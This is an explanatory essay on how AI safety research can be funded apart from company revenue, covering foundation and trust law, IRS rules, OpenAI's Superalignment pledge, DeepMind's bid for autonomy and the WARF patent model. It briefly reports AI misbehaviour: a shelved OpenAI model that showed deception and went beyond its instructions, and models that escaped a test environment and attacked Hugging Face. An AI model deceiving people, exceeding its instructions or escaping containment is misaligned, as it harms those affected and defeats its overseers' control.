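# Separating AI companies' commercial revenue from the funding of safety research

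## What separation means and the legal tools for it

AI companies pay for much of the research into whether their own products are safe. Safety research aims to understand, test and reduce the harm AI systems could do. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluation (testing what a model can and will do). When a company's own staff do this work on its operating budget, their pay comes from sales that their findings may delay. Companies, donors and lawyers can make this funding less dependent on sales by using foundations that hold patents, endowments built on company shares, trusts, and grant-makers outside the company. Most of these tools are borrowed from older industries.

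A case from September 2026 shows how safety research and commercial revenue are tied together. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The company's own testing thus led it to cancel a product launch at a time when launches mattered a great deal. A few weeks earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported that OpenAI regarded sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream, even as it restricted the strongest cybersecurity features of an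 earlier Astra model to a handful of partners. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were also preparing for expected share offerings, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Here the company acted on the safety finding, which is real evidence that a company will sometimes give up a launch on its own researchers' advice. It is weaker evidence about the research budget, because executives can still cut the testers' funds the following year if the money comes from an ordinary operating budget, and a release decision reveals little about projects that nobody funded.

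### Ownership, decisions and the size of the budget

People who call a research fund "separate" from a company may mean that someone other than the company owns the source of the money, that someone else decides how to spend it, or that the amount does not depend on how well the company is doing. A structure can achieve one of these without achieving the others.

Suppose an AI company promises an outside panel of scientists $20 million a year and lets the panel pick the projects. The panel controls the spending, but the company still owns the revenue and can stop paying when the contract ends. Now suppose the company instead gives a single cash payment of $400 million to a new nonprofit whose directors it appoints and can dismiss. The nonprofit owns the money, and a bad year for the company doesn't shrink the budget, but the company's appointees choose every project.

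A gift of shares can move ownership and decisions out of the company while leaving the research budget dependent on its share price. Say a founder gives $1 billion of company stock to a foundation with an independent board. If the foundation spends 5 percent of its assets each year, it has $50 million for research. If the share price halves, it has $25 million, and its board can see that a damaging safety finding might cause the same fall. The proportional loss to an endowment is the proportional fall in the share price multiplied by the endowment's concentration, the share of it held in that company's stock, provided the other assets hold their value. At 10 percent concentration, a halving of the price would reduce the endowment by a twentieth and the research budget to $47.5 million. Selling the shares therefore makes the foundation more independent, but it gives up any later growth in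 the company and any votes that came with the stock.

Four questions bring these differences out in any particular arrangement:

1. Who owns the source of income, whether that is revenue, shares, patents or a pool of cash?
2. Who chooses the topics and controls publication?
3. Does the budget follow the company's value?
4. Who controls access to the models or data?

Topic choice deserves as much attention as publication. A funder that never interferes with results can still have agenda influence, meaning an effect on which questions researchers study. Access is a separate matter from funding. A researcher with a secure salary from an unconnected source still cannot examine an unreleased model unless the company allows it, and no foundation or trust can give that permission on the company's behalf.

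### What each legal form can bind

A US nonprofit corporation may not issue stock, pay dividends or distribute profits to the people who control it. Carlson and Calder (2018), in *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets*, call these limits the "nondistribution constraint". The nonprofit may still pay reasonable salaries. To become a tax-exempt charity after incorporating, it must also apply to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, usually for status under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code.

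Organizations with that status are either public charities or private foundations. A public charity qualifies through broad public support or its type of activity, and it faces lighter rules. A private foundation usually draws on one source of money and must meet federal rules on yearly payout, dealings with insiders and business ownership. A research fund that gets all its money from one AI company or one founder will tend to be a private foundation unless it qualifies as a public charity on some other ground. The law requires both kinds to use their money for charitable purposes, but it doesn't require them to choose well among those purposes.

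A nonprofit may also own a business. Lawyers sometimes call a nonprofit parent with a for-profit subsidiary a "tandem entity". OpenAI began as a public charity and later added a for-profit subsidiary. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Example Is Lesson for Nonprofit Tandem Entity Formation* (2024) sets out the main constraints on this structure. The charity may not provide assets to the subsidiary, including intellectual property, which is hard to value, or otherwise benefit its investors, without receiving at least fair market value. Pay for people in control must be reasonable, counting any equity they receive from the related business. Separate lawyers should represent the two sides, and each should have directors without a personal stake in the other. Bloomberg Law also warns that a tandem entity cannot succeed if its nonprofit and for-profit operations compete with each other. A safety finding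 that delays a product is a clear example of such competition. The parent has the legal power to decide in favor of safety, but if most of its wealth is stock in the subsidiary, it loses money by doing so.

The public benefit corporation is a much looser form, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. By Carlson and Calder's count, 31 states had passed laws for such companies by 2016. The form gives directors legal protection if they choose safety over profit, but it doesn't require the company to set aside money for research. Profits still belong to the shareholders, and the IRS does not treat these companies as tax-exempt. Under Delaware's statute, only stockholders above a minimum holding may sue over the balancing duty, so the public cannot.

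An ordinary limited liability company (LLC) places the fewest limits on its owners. Their operating agreement can name a public purpose, but they can usually amend it. They don't have to spend a set amount each year, and they may take the profits. This freedom attracts some donors, since an LLC can both make grants and invest in businesses. A variant, the low-profit LLC or "L3C", must have a charitable or educational purpose but may distribute profits to its owners. Nine states adopted it from 2008 onward, and Carlson and Calder note that North Carolina has since repealed its law.

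In a purpose trust, trustees hold property to advance a stated purpose rather than to benefit named people. Older trust law generally required beneficiaries who could take a careless trustee to court. Charitable trusts were an exception because the attorney general could enforce them. For noncharitable purposes, some states let the trust document or a court appoint an enforcer. Trustees with voting shares can influence who sits on a company's board, as the trust that chooses some of Anthropic's directors does, but they have no research budget unless the trust also holds something that yields cash.

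A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor gives up ownership of the money and keeps only the privilege of recommending where it goes. The separation is legally complete, but the charity will usually follow the recommendation, so a donor whose fortune comes from AI may keep choosing research topics long after the gift. Federal law also doesn't require individual accounts to pay out any money each year.

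### Federal rules for private foundations

A private foundation is the natural home for a large gift from a single company or founder. Congress restricted foundations' business holdings in 1969 to make it harder for people to keep control of a company by moving its shares into a foundation, according to IRS guidance. Under the general limit, described in the IRS's *Excess business holdings of private foundation defined*, a foundation may hold up to 20 percent of a corporation's voting stock, minus the percentage held by its insiders, or "disqualified persons." The accounting firm RSM US lists these as officers, directors and trustees; substantial contributors (generally those who have given at least 2 percent of the foundation's total support); owners of more than 20 percent of a substantial contributor; and certain relatives.

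If a founder keeps 12 percent of a company's votes, the foundation can hold up to 8 percent. The IRS also counts shares that insiders hold through other companies. In its example, an insider owns half of a company that owns 80 percent of another, so the IRS attributes 40 percent of the second company to the insider. That leaves the foundation with only a small allowance of 2 percent.

That small allowance is one of several exceptions. A foundation, together with certain related foundations, may always hold up to 2 percent of a company's voting stock and 2 percent of the value of all its shares. If an outsider has effective control of the company, the combined limit for the foundation and its insiders rises to 35 percent. A foundation may hold any amount of nonvoting stock as long as the insiders together hold no more than 20 percent of the votes (or 35 percent where an outsider has control).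 This last exception may be the most useful for AI money because a foundation could own a large economic interest in a company without votes, which separates the income from control of the business.

Since 2018, the U.S. Code has allowed a foundation to own a whole company under strict conditions. The foundation must hold all the voting stock and must not have bought any of its stake. The company must pay its net operating income to the foundation within 120 days of the year's end, after setting aside a reasonable reserve for its own needs. No substantial contributor or member of a contributor's family may work for the company or serve as a director, and most of the foundation's board must be people who do not run the company. An AI company would fail these tests if outside investors held voting stock or if a founder who is a substantial contributor still ran it.

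A foundation that receives too large a block of stock as a gift has five years to sell the excess. The Treasury can grant five more years for an unusually large and complex gift if the foundation has tried diligently to sell but could only have done so at a price well below market value. During those years, the research budget may stay fully exposed to the company. The limits also cap only the share of the company a foundation owns, so a foundation can comply with them while holding all its assets in that company's stock. For example, its only asset could be a 2 percent stake in a company worth $500 billion, which would be worth $10 billion. A separate rule taxes investments that jeopardize a foundation's charitable purposes, but the tax applies when a foundation makes an investment, so it affects what the foundation buys far more than stock it receives as a gift.

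The payout rule sets a minimum for the foundation's yearly spending. The calculation starts with 5 percent of the market value of the foundation's assets, excluding those it uses directly for its charitable work, according to the U.S. Code. Certain taxes are then subtracted and items such as repaid grants are added back, according to the IRS's *Tax on private foundation failure to distribute income*. A laboratory or computing cluster used by the foundation's own researchers would be excluded from the asset value. Grants to other charities count toward the minimum, the foundation may set money aside for certain major projects for up to 60 months, and spending above the minimum carries forward for five years. Operating foundations, which carry out charitable work themselves, are exempt from the tax for failing to pay out if they meet the statutory tests, according to the IRS's manual on these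 taxes.

Because the floor is a percentage of current market value, it moves with the share price. It makes a rich foundation spend, so donors can't leave money there indefinitely, but it doesn't steady a budget that depends on one stock. A foundation whose shares pay no dividend must also raise the cash to meet the floor, in most cases by selling some shares each year.

Self-dealing rules cover transactions between a foundation and its insiders. The IRS lists sales, leases, loans, providing goods or services, payments to insiders, and transfers of the foundation's income or assets for an insider's benefit. RSM US points out that the ban generally applies even when the terms favor the foundation. There is an exception for reasonable pay for necessary personal services. JD Supra's *Now that we’ve scared you with the potentially high taxes for self-dealing* describes another for goods, services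 or facilities that an insider supplies free for exclusively charitable use.

Under this ban, an AI company that is a substantial contributor to a private foundation could not sell that foundation access to its models or rent it computing power, even at a discount. It could donate both, but a donor can withdraw a donation, so the rule pushes access toward the arrangement that gives the company the most discretion. The ban also applies when the foundation is the seller or landlord. The IRS's *Private foundations* gives the example of an agricultural research foundation that rents office space to insiders whose businesses work in the same field. The rental is banned despite the shared subject because it contributes nothing important to the research.

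Congress set two levels of tax for breaking each rule, a modest one at first and a heavier one if nobody corrects the breach. The rates in the table come from the IRS's *Taxes on excess business holdings*, *Taxes on failure to distribute income* and *Taxes on self-dealing*, and, for jeopardizing investments, from the U.S. Code.

| Rule | First tax | Tax if the breach continues |
|---|---|---|
| Business holdings | 10% of the excess holding | 200% |
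| Yearly payout | 30% of the shortfall | 100% |
| Self-dealing | 10% of the amount on the insider; 5% on a manager who knowingly took part | 200% on the insider; 50% on a manager who refuses to correct it |
| Jeopardizing investments | 10% of the amount on the foundation; 10% on a manager who knowingly took part | 25% on the foundation; 5% on a manager who refuses to undo it |

Public charities are exempt from nearly all of these rules. But the statute extends the limit on business holdings to donor-advised funds, and they cannot use the exception for wholly owned companies.

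### Royalties

A research body can also fund itself with patent royalties. Tax-exempt organizations owe tax on income from a regular business unrelated to their purpose, but the IRS's *Publication 598* excludes royalties, dividends and interest. The exclusion covers royalties from patents that inventors assign to a nonprofit in return for a percentage of future royalties. This is the basic arrangement of a patent-holding foundation, a separate nonprofit that owns and licenses inventions and gives the income to research.

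The nonprofit has to be the real owner of the patents for its license income to count as royalties. An older IRS training text describes a ruling that if inventors or their institutions remain the beneficial owners and the nonprofit holds only legal title, the money it keeps is payment for services, not a royalty. If a nonprofit licenses patents to a company and owns more than half of that company by vote or value, the royalties are taxable to the extent that they reduce the company's net unrelated income. Otherwise the company could reduce its tax bill by paying its profits to its exempt owner as license fees.

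Business-holdings law also lets a private foundation own all of a patent-holding company that draws at least 95 percent of its gross income from passive sources, including royalties, because the statute does not count such a company as a business enterprise. However, if the licensee is an AI company that pays a percentage of its sales, a budget funded by the royalties still depends on those sales, just as one funded by dividends would.

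An organization that mainly does fundamental research and makes the results freely available pays no tax on research income, whoever the client is. The IRS does not count routine product testing of the kind that accompanies commercial operations as research. A nonprofit's fees for testing a company's model could therefore fall outside this exemption, but the nonprofit would owe tax on them only if the testing were not substantially related to its charitable purpose.

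### Who can enforce a charitable purpose

Tax penalties enforce the conditions of a charity's tax benefits, while state attorneys general are mainly responsible for enforcing its charitable purpose. The beneficiaries of a private trust can sue to enforce it, but a charitable trust serves the public at large. English courts therefore let the Crown's senior lawyer represent the public, as The ALI Adviser recounts from an American Law Institute draft. American attorneys general inherited this role, which covers charities of every legal form.

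State attorneys general have considerable powers over nonprofits on paper. Carlson and Calder report that under the model nonprofit statute, which most states have adopted in some version, an attorney general can stop acts outside a corporation's powers, remove directors, and ask a court to dissolve the organization. Nonprofits must often give notice before they merge or sell significant assets. But an attorney general may not overrule trustees on matters within their discretion, so this kind of enforcement largely can't prevent a company from influencing a research agenda. An attorney general could go to court if the directors of a safety research foundation spent its endowment on advertising for an AI company. If they funded only topics that the company found harmless, there would probably be no breach to allege, because choosing among worthy projects is the directors' job.

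The other problem is regulators' limited capacity. Goodwin argues in *Donor Standing to Enforce Charitable Gifts* that the difficulties facing attorneys general make it virtually impossible for them to monitor how each charity uses its restricted gifts. Carlson and Calder, who were assistant attorneys general, add that the IRS has been examining fewer exempt organizations, which leaves more of the work to the states.

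Donors usually cannot enforce the terms of a charitable gift. Once the gift is complete, the money belongs to the charity and the benefit to the public, so the donor has no more legal interest in it than anyone else. The CALI textbook *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts* states that a donor has no authority to enforce the trust unless its terms provide otherwise. A funder who worries that the charity will drift from its purpose can therefore write a right to sue into the founding document.

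Courts and legislatures have also allowed some donors and trustees to sue. Kansas, Iowa and North Carolina have statutes that let donors sue, and courts in five more states have recently allowed it, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Protecting Donor Intent*. One of the five is New York, where the majority in *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center* held that the estate of a man who had given money for alcoholism treatment could sue the hospital that received it. A dissent argued that only the attorney general had that right. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, a California court let a minority of a charity's trustees sue the majority over an alleged diversion of its assets. Choosing board members is therefore also a means of enforcement, because one dissenting trustee may be able to bring a case that no donor could.

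Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI seed money, sued the company, alleging that it had broken a promise to operate as a charitable trust. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the claim go forward and found that Musk had not lost standing by routing the $38 million he gave through another body, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Musk wanted $150 billion in damages redirected to a charitable trust, Fortune (2026) reported. In May the jury found unanimously that he had sued too late. The jury never decided whether anyone had breached a charitable trust, Michigan Public (2026) noted.

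## Safety research paid for from a lab's own revenue

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each keep safety research in-house and fund it from an ordinary company research budget. Executives set that budget and can change it the next quarter without explaining why to anyone outside. The budget has no charitable purpose that an attorney general or a donor could enforce.

When a lab pays for safety research from its own revenue, its executives choose the topics and control publication, and the budget depends on the company's business performance and its other spending priorities. The company also decides who may examine its models. This can help in-house researchers, because their employer can let them study a model months before its release.

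### How revenue can shape the agenda

Revenue can influence research without anyone telling a researcher to change a result. Executives decide how many safety researchers to employ and often pay them partly in shares, so a researcher's savings may depend on the success of the product she is testing. In May 2024, Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements allowing it to take back their vested equity if they publicly criticized the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never enforced the clause and was changing its paperwork. Even so, some of Kahn's sources would speak only anonymously because they feared losing their shares.

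Safety researchers also compete with products for computing power. A company can use the same chips to serve paying customers, to train its next model or to study the risks of its current one. As demand for its products grows, the company gives up more income whenever it assigns chips to safety work. A safety team can therefore run short of computing power while the company is doing well.

Competition affects which research topics get money. TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026) reports that Altman sent a "code red" memo in December 2025 calling for improvements to ChatGPT after rivals' models had won praise. OpenAI refused or cut back funding requests from researchers on projects other than language models. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that the company remained committed to long-term research and that putting models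 into use made its science faster and more rigorous. The teams short of resources included those behind the image and video generators DALL-E and Sora, so the pressure was on research far from the main product and not on safety in particular.

When a lab pays for safety research from its own revenue, its managers decide what researchers may publish. TechBriefly quotes an OpenAI researcher's farewell message about a "growing tension" between rigorous analysis and informally promoting the company. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team studying readiness for artificial general intelligence (a single system as capable as any person), gave limits on publishing as one reason for leaving in October 2024, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Even a director could face this kind of pressure. Fortune (2024) reported that chief executive Sam Altman had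 criticized Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, for coauthoring a safety paper that implicitly criticized the company.

Release deadlines limit how much time researchers have to find problems. The newsletter aidatumpoint, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, quotes a July 2026 memo in which Chen told staff that demands on safety were increasing because "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and release cycles had shortened. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. A simplified six-page card followed three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). During those three weeks, the public was using a model whose test results outsiders could not read, though the late card doesn't prove that the testing was late.

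### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute

The best-documented case of a safety budget inside an AI company began on July 5, 2023, when OpenAI announced its Superalignment team. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team, which had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023).

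In the spring of 2023, Altman stopped talking about endowing a prize and argued for an in-house team instead, according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. An endowed prize could have put money beyond the reach of the company's next budget. The team got a public promise, which Leike later described to the reporters as "a pretty effective retention tool."

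OpenAI's 20 percent pledge covered only the compute it had secured by July 2023, so the pledged share of its total compute would shrink as it bought more. If the company had 100 units then and 500 two years later, the pledge would cover 20 units, or 4 percent of the new total. OpenAI also dedicated the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, not to the team alone, and expected "many teams to contribute". The announcement gave no yearly schedule. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

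Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never gave it close to 20 percent, however the promise was interpreted. The team received far less through the company's regular compute budget, which executives reassessed every quarter. It could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings, but senior staff routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team when requests were refused, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage kept it from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

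Four people who worked on or closely with the team later told Farrow and Marantz that it got only between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute, and a researcher said most of that was on the oldest chips. When Leike complained, Murati told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for profit-making work, which the company disputes.

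These percentages don't all measure the same thing. One or two percent of OpenAI's total compute in 2024 could be a larger share of what it had in July 2023, and alignment work by other teams might count toward the pledge. But Kahn's sources compared the team's compute with the July 2023 amount and still found it far short of the pledge. OpenAI could have made up the difference in later years, but it closed the team after ten months.

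The sources disagreed about why the team struggled. Five said that its access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Altman, who soon returned. Another said the problems had existed from the start. The sources thought Sutskever was the only team member with enough standing in the company to get it chips, and he never went back to work after Altman's return. Office politics may have hurt the team as much as commercial demand did. Controlling its own budget would have given the team some protection against both.

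OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned days later, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The company moved the team's roughly 25 remaining members to other work. At least six other safety researchers, from various teams, had left in the preceding months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained by August, and that people were "individually giving up".

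Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and promised to raise the company's safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models under development much more than theories of how to make far more powerful future systems safe. This was scientifically defensible, since researchers can learn a lot from experiments on real models, but it also moved the agenda toward work the company needed for its next release.

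### OpenAI's later safety teams

OpenAI also dissolved Brundage's AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). That article calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, but Mission Alignment's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission that AGI should benefit everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI transferred the team's seven employees to other teams. Closing it probably ended far less technical research than closing Superalignment did.

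In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organizations. Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him in the interim. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts the merger as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, followed in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

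The Financial Times then reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, but the newspaper did not withdraw its report. In a statement added to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

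Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate parts of the work, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether that still counts as a team. OpenAI described the change as streamlining. It was preparing for a share offering, and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT.

Team closures are better evidence of how long a research program is likely to last than of how much safety research a company does, because people who change teams may continue the same work. Superalignment had a four-year goal but lasted less than a year. Its researchers had no contract, endowment or outside board that could have kept the program going after its leaders left.

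### DeepMind's attempt to separate from Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory founded in 2010, for $400 million in 2014. According to Smith of the news site Sifted, DeepMind ran largely independently for years, with Google's money and hardware and the freedom to do research that had no obvious product. Its leaders still wanted more control over sensitive work, and they tried to change the laboratory's legal structure.

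DeepMind spent years asking Google for an independent legal structure, according to a May 2021 Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Its proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofit groups use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Google ended the talks in April 2021. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

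DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman had also looked for outside money, and persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion toward independence. Lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let the laboratory go. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) describes this account, which comes from Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. The pledge couldn't secure independence because Google owned DeepMind and could refuse to sell. Founders who want a separate structure have far more bargaining power before they sell their company than after.

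Independence might not have made DeepMind's research less commercial. Google's cash let its scientists pursue long-range ideas without worrying much about revenue, Axios notes, while OpenAI was testing advertisements and projecting a $14 billion loss for 2026. Hoffman's $1 billion would cover losses on that scale for less than a month. An independent DeepMind that wanted to keep building the most advanced models would soon have needed other investors or products of its own. Separating only the safety research would have cost much less, but the proposal was to separate DeepMind as a whole.

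A wealthy parent company can also change its priorities. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the lab had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for research papers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers needed several approvals and that some papers faced a six-month embargo. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind blocked other papers entirely, including ones with sensitive information about its Gemini models or comparisons that made Gemini look bad. DeepMind maintained that the new process helped researchers by giving them clarity early on, according to Berkowitz in *Shifting Tides*.

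Much of this is ordinary commercial secrecy about how to build better models and has little to do with safety. But DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A lab can have good security reasons to delay such a paper, since attackers could use it, but it has no comparable reason to withhold a finding that Gemini performs worse than a rival. If managers remove unflattering comparisons, the published record will make a company's models look better than its own researchers know them to be.

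By August 2026, Hassabis had stepped down as chief executive during a major restructuring that followed model delays and a series of prominent departures (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). The freedom DeepMind's scientists had enjoyed always depended on Google, and no legal structure preserved it for whoever came next.

### Which safety topics companies published

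A company's influence on its research agenda is hard to see in single cases, because companies rarely announce the projects they declined to fund. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) looked for this influence in published papers. Delaney, Guest and Williams searched a large preprint server and the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for research on developing AI without large-scale accidents or misuse. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or its first author worked at one of the three companies. They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 and assigned each to whichever of 11 research approaches fit it best.

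| Approach | Aim of the research | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgments, even for tasks people find hard to judge | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal workings into concepts people can understand | 19 |
| Robustness | Prevent bad behavior on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
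| Power-seeking tendencies | Detect and reduce attempts by AI systems to gain power | 3 |
| Honest AI | Make models report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove a model's ability to do certain dangerous tasks | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create simple examples of deceptive AI and test safety methods on them | 1 |
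| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting with each other | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 |

The four largest categories account for 69 of the 80 papers. To judge whether this pattern would last, Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives for companies to pursue each approach: a better reputation, help complying with regulation, and more useful products. The product incentive is strong for human feedback. Researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward answers that people rate highly, as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend customers.

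*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* lists three approaches that had few or no papers and that companies seemed unlikely to gain much more reason to pursue: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. It suggests that progress on them might be slow without money or effort from governments, philanthropists, academics or civil society. The list does not include control of untrusted AIs, which also had no papers.

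The counts are consistent with companies favoring safety research that has commercial value, but don't prove that they do. Without a comparison group of university researchers, it is unclear whether a topic had few papers for commercial reasons or because it was new or looked unpromising to everyone. Interpretability ranked second despite having no obvious link to sales. The authors consider it relatively unproblematic to publish, whereas some robustness research could teach attackers how to defeat a company's defenses. The ranking may therefore partly reflect what companies were willing to release.

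The dataset also leaves out unpublished work and research that companies shared outside papers, and it gives a small experiment the same weight as a project that took years. Many papers could have fitted several categories. The analysis deliberately excludes the values of employees and leaders, which might lead a company to do more safety research than expected from its incentives. An earlier version had to be corrected because faulty code had excluded some relevant papers. The data stop in July 2024, soon after Superalignment closed, so they don't cover what the companies have studied since.

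### The case for keeping the research inside

OpenAI argued for in-house work in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a grant to outside researchers. Some alignment research needs the newest models and a lot of compute, which independent researchers often can't get. A developer can also build safeguards into a model during training, release the model gradually and learn from the problems that appear.

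In early August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. An outside group that could study only released models would have learned of those abilities too late. The fellowship that OpenAI launched in 2026 for outside safety researchers offered them credits to use its models but no access to internal systems, The Next Web reported.

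However, in-house researchers have the advantage of early access partly because companies choose not to share it. OpenAI could let an outside laboratory examine an unreleased model without paying that laboratory's salaries. The benefits of early access are a reason to let researchers study unreleased models, but they don't determine who should employ those researchers or choose their topics.

The argument from compute is weaker, because in-house researchers benefit from the company's compute only when executives put their work ahead of other uses. The Superalignment team worked inside a company that had enormous computing resources and had publicly promised it a share, but the team still couldn't get enough chips for its most ambitious projects. An outside group with a smaller but guaranteed allocation might have planned its experiments better.

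Close contact with engineers has clearer benefits and is the best defense of OpenAI's 2026 reorganization. A central risk team can become a place where warnings are "filed rather than acted on", as The Next Web puts it, because the people who write the assessments don't build the models. Specialists who work beside the engineers can raise a problem while there is still time to fix it, but they may also share the engineers' deadlines. OpenAI has not said who made the August decision to slow its model, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new arrangement helped.

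OpenAI paused AI training for two weeks and announced new security protocols after its models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). The pause was a real sacrifice during a race with other companies, but it was also a response to a public incident that had drawn in regulators and members of Congress. Research on dangers that have not yet caused a public incident has to compete for money without that pressure.

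Safety work that improves a product has the most secure place in a company's budget. Customers want models that follow instructions and don't produce offensive answers, so a company has reason to keep paying for research on human feedback even when it is cutting costs elsewhere. A philanthropist who funded the same research might add little. Work with no customer, such as a formal proof method that might be ready in ten years, has a less secure place in the budget, so philanthropic funding might add more there. OpenAI partly agrees. It wrote that in many kinds of useful inquiry "labs do not retain a comparative advantage", and that independent teams should explore theoretical ideas that may not fit any one company's plans.

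## A foundation that holds the patents: the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation

The safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind owned nothing that earned money, so their budgets depended on company executives. By contrast, a separate nonprofit, the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation (WARF), owns patents on inventions by the University of Wisconsin's scientists. It licenses the patents to companies, invests the proceeds and gives the university a grant every year. WARF began in 1925 with one professor's method for adding vitamin D to food. By June 2025 it had $3.43 billion in assets, or $2.39 billion after subtracting its debts, according to WARF's *Financial Report* (2025).

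### How a vitamin patent became an endowment

Harry Steenbock, a biochemist at the university, found that exposing some foods to ultraviolet light could enable them to prevent rickets, a disease that deforms children's bones. He applied for a patent in 1924, and *Patenting University Research* (Apple, 1989) attributes that decision to several motives. Steenbock feared that quacks would exploit the discovery, and a Chicago drugstore was soon selling "Bottled Sunshine" for $1.25. He hoped that royalties would pay for more research. He also wanted to keep the process away from margarine makers, who competed with Wisconsin's butter producers.

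Steenbock first offered the patents to the university, but its board of regents moved slowly and was reluctant to invest unless he guaranteed repayment. In 1921 two Chicagoans had proposed that an independent corporation, run by friends of a university, handle the business side and pass the profits to research. Steenbock discussed the plan with two deans, one of whom recruited alumni to carry it out. Nine alumni contributed $100 each.

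A group of New York business people had already founded a similar body, Research Corporation, in 1912. Frederick Cottrell had given the Smithsonian the rights to his electrical precipitator, a device that removes particles from industrial smoke. The Smithsonian's trustees didn't want to run a business, so Research Corporation managed the patents and passed on the earnings. It also handled inventions for universities, including Columbia. It later split its grant-making from its technology licensing, while WARF still does both. The split would appeal to anyone worried about commercial influence, because the people who choose grants no longer have to defend patents or negotiate with licensees.

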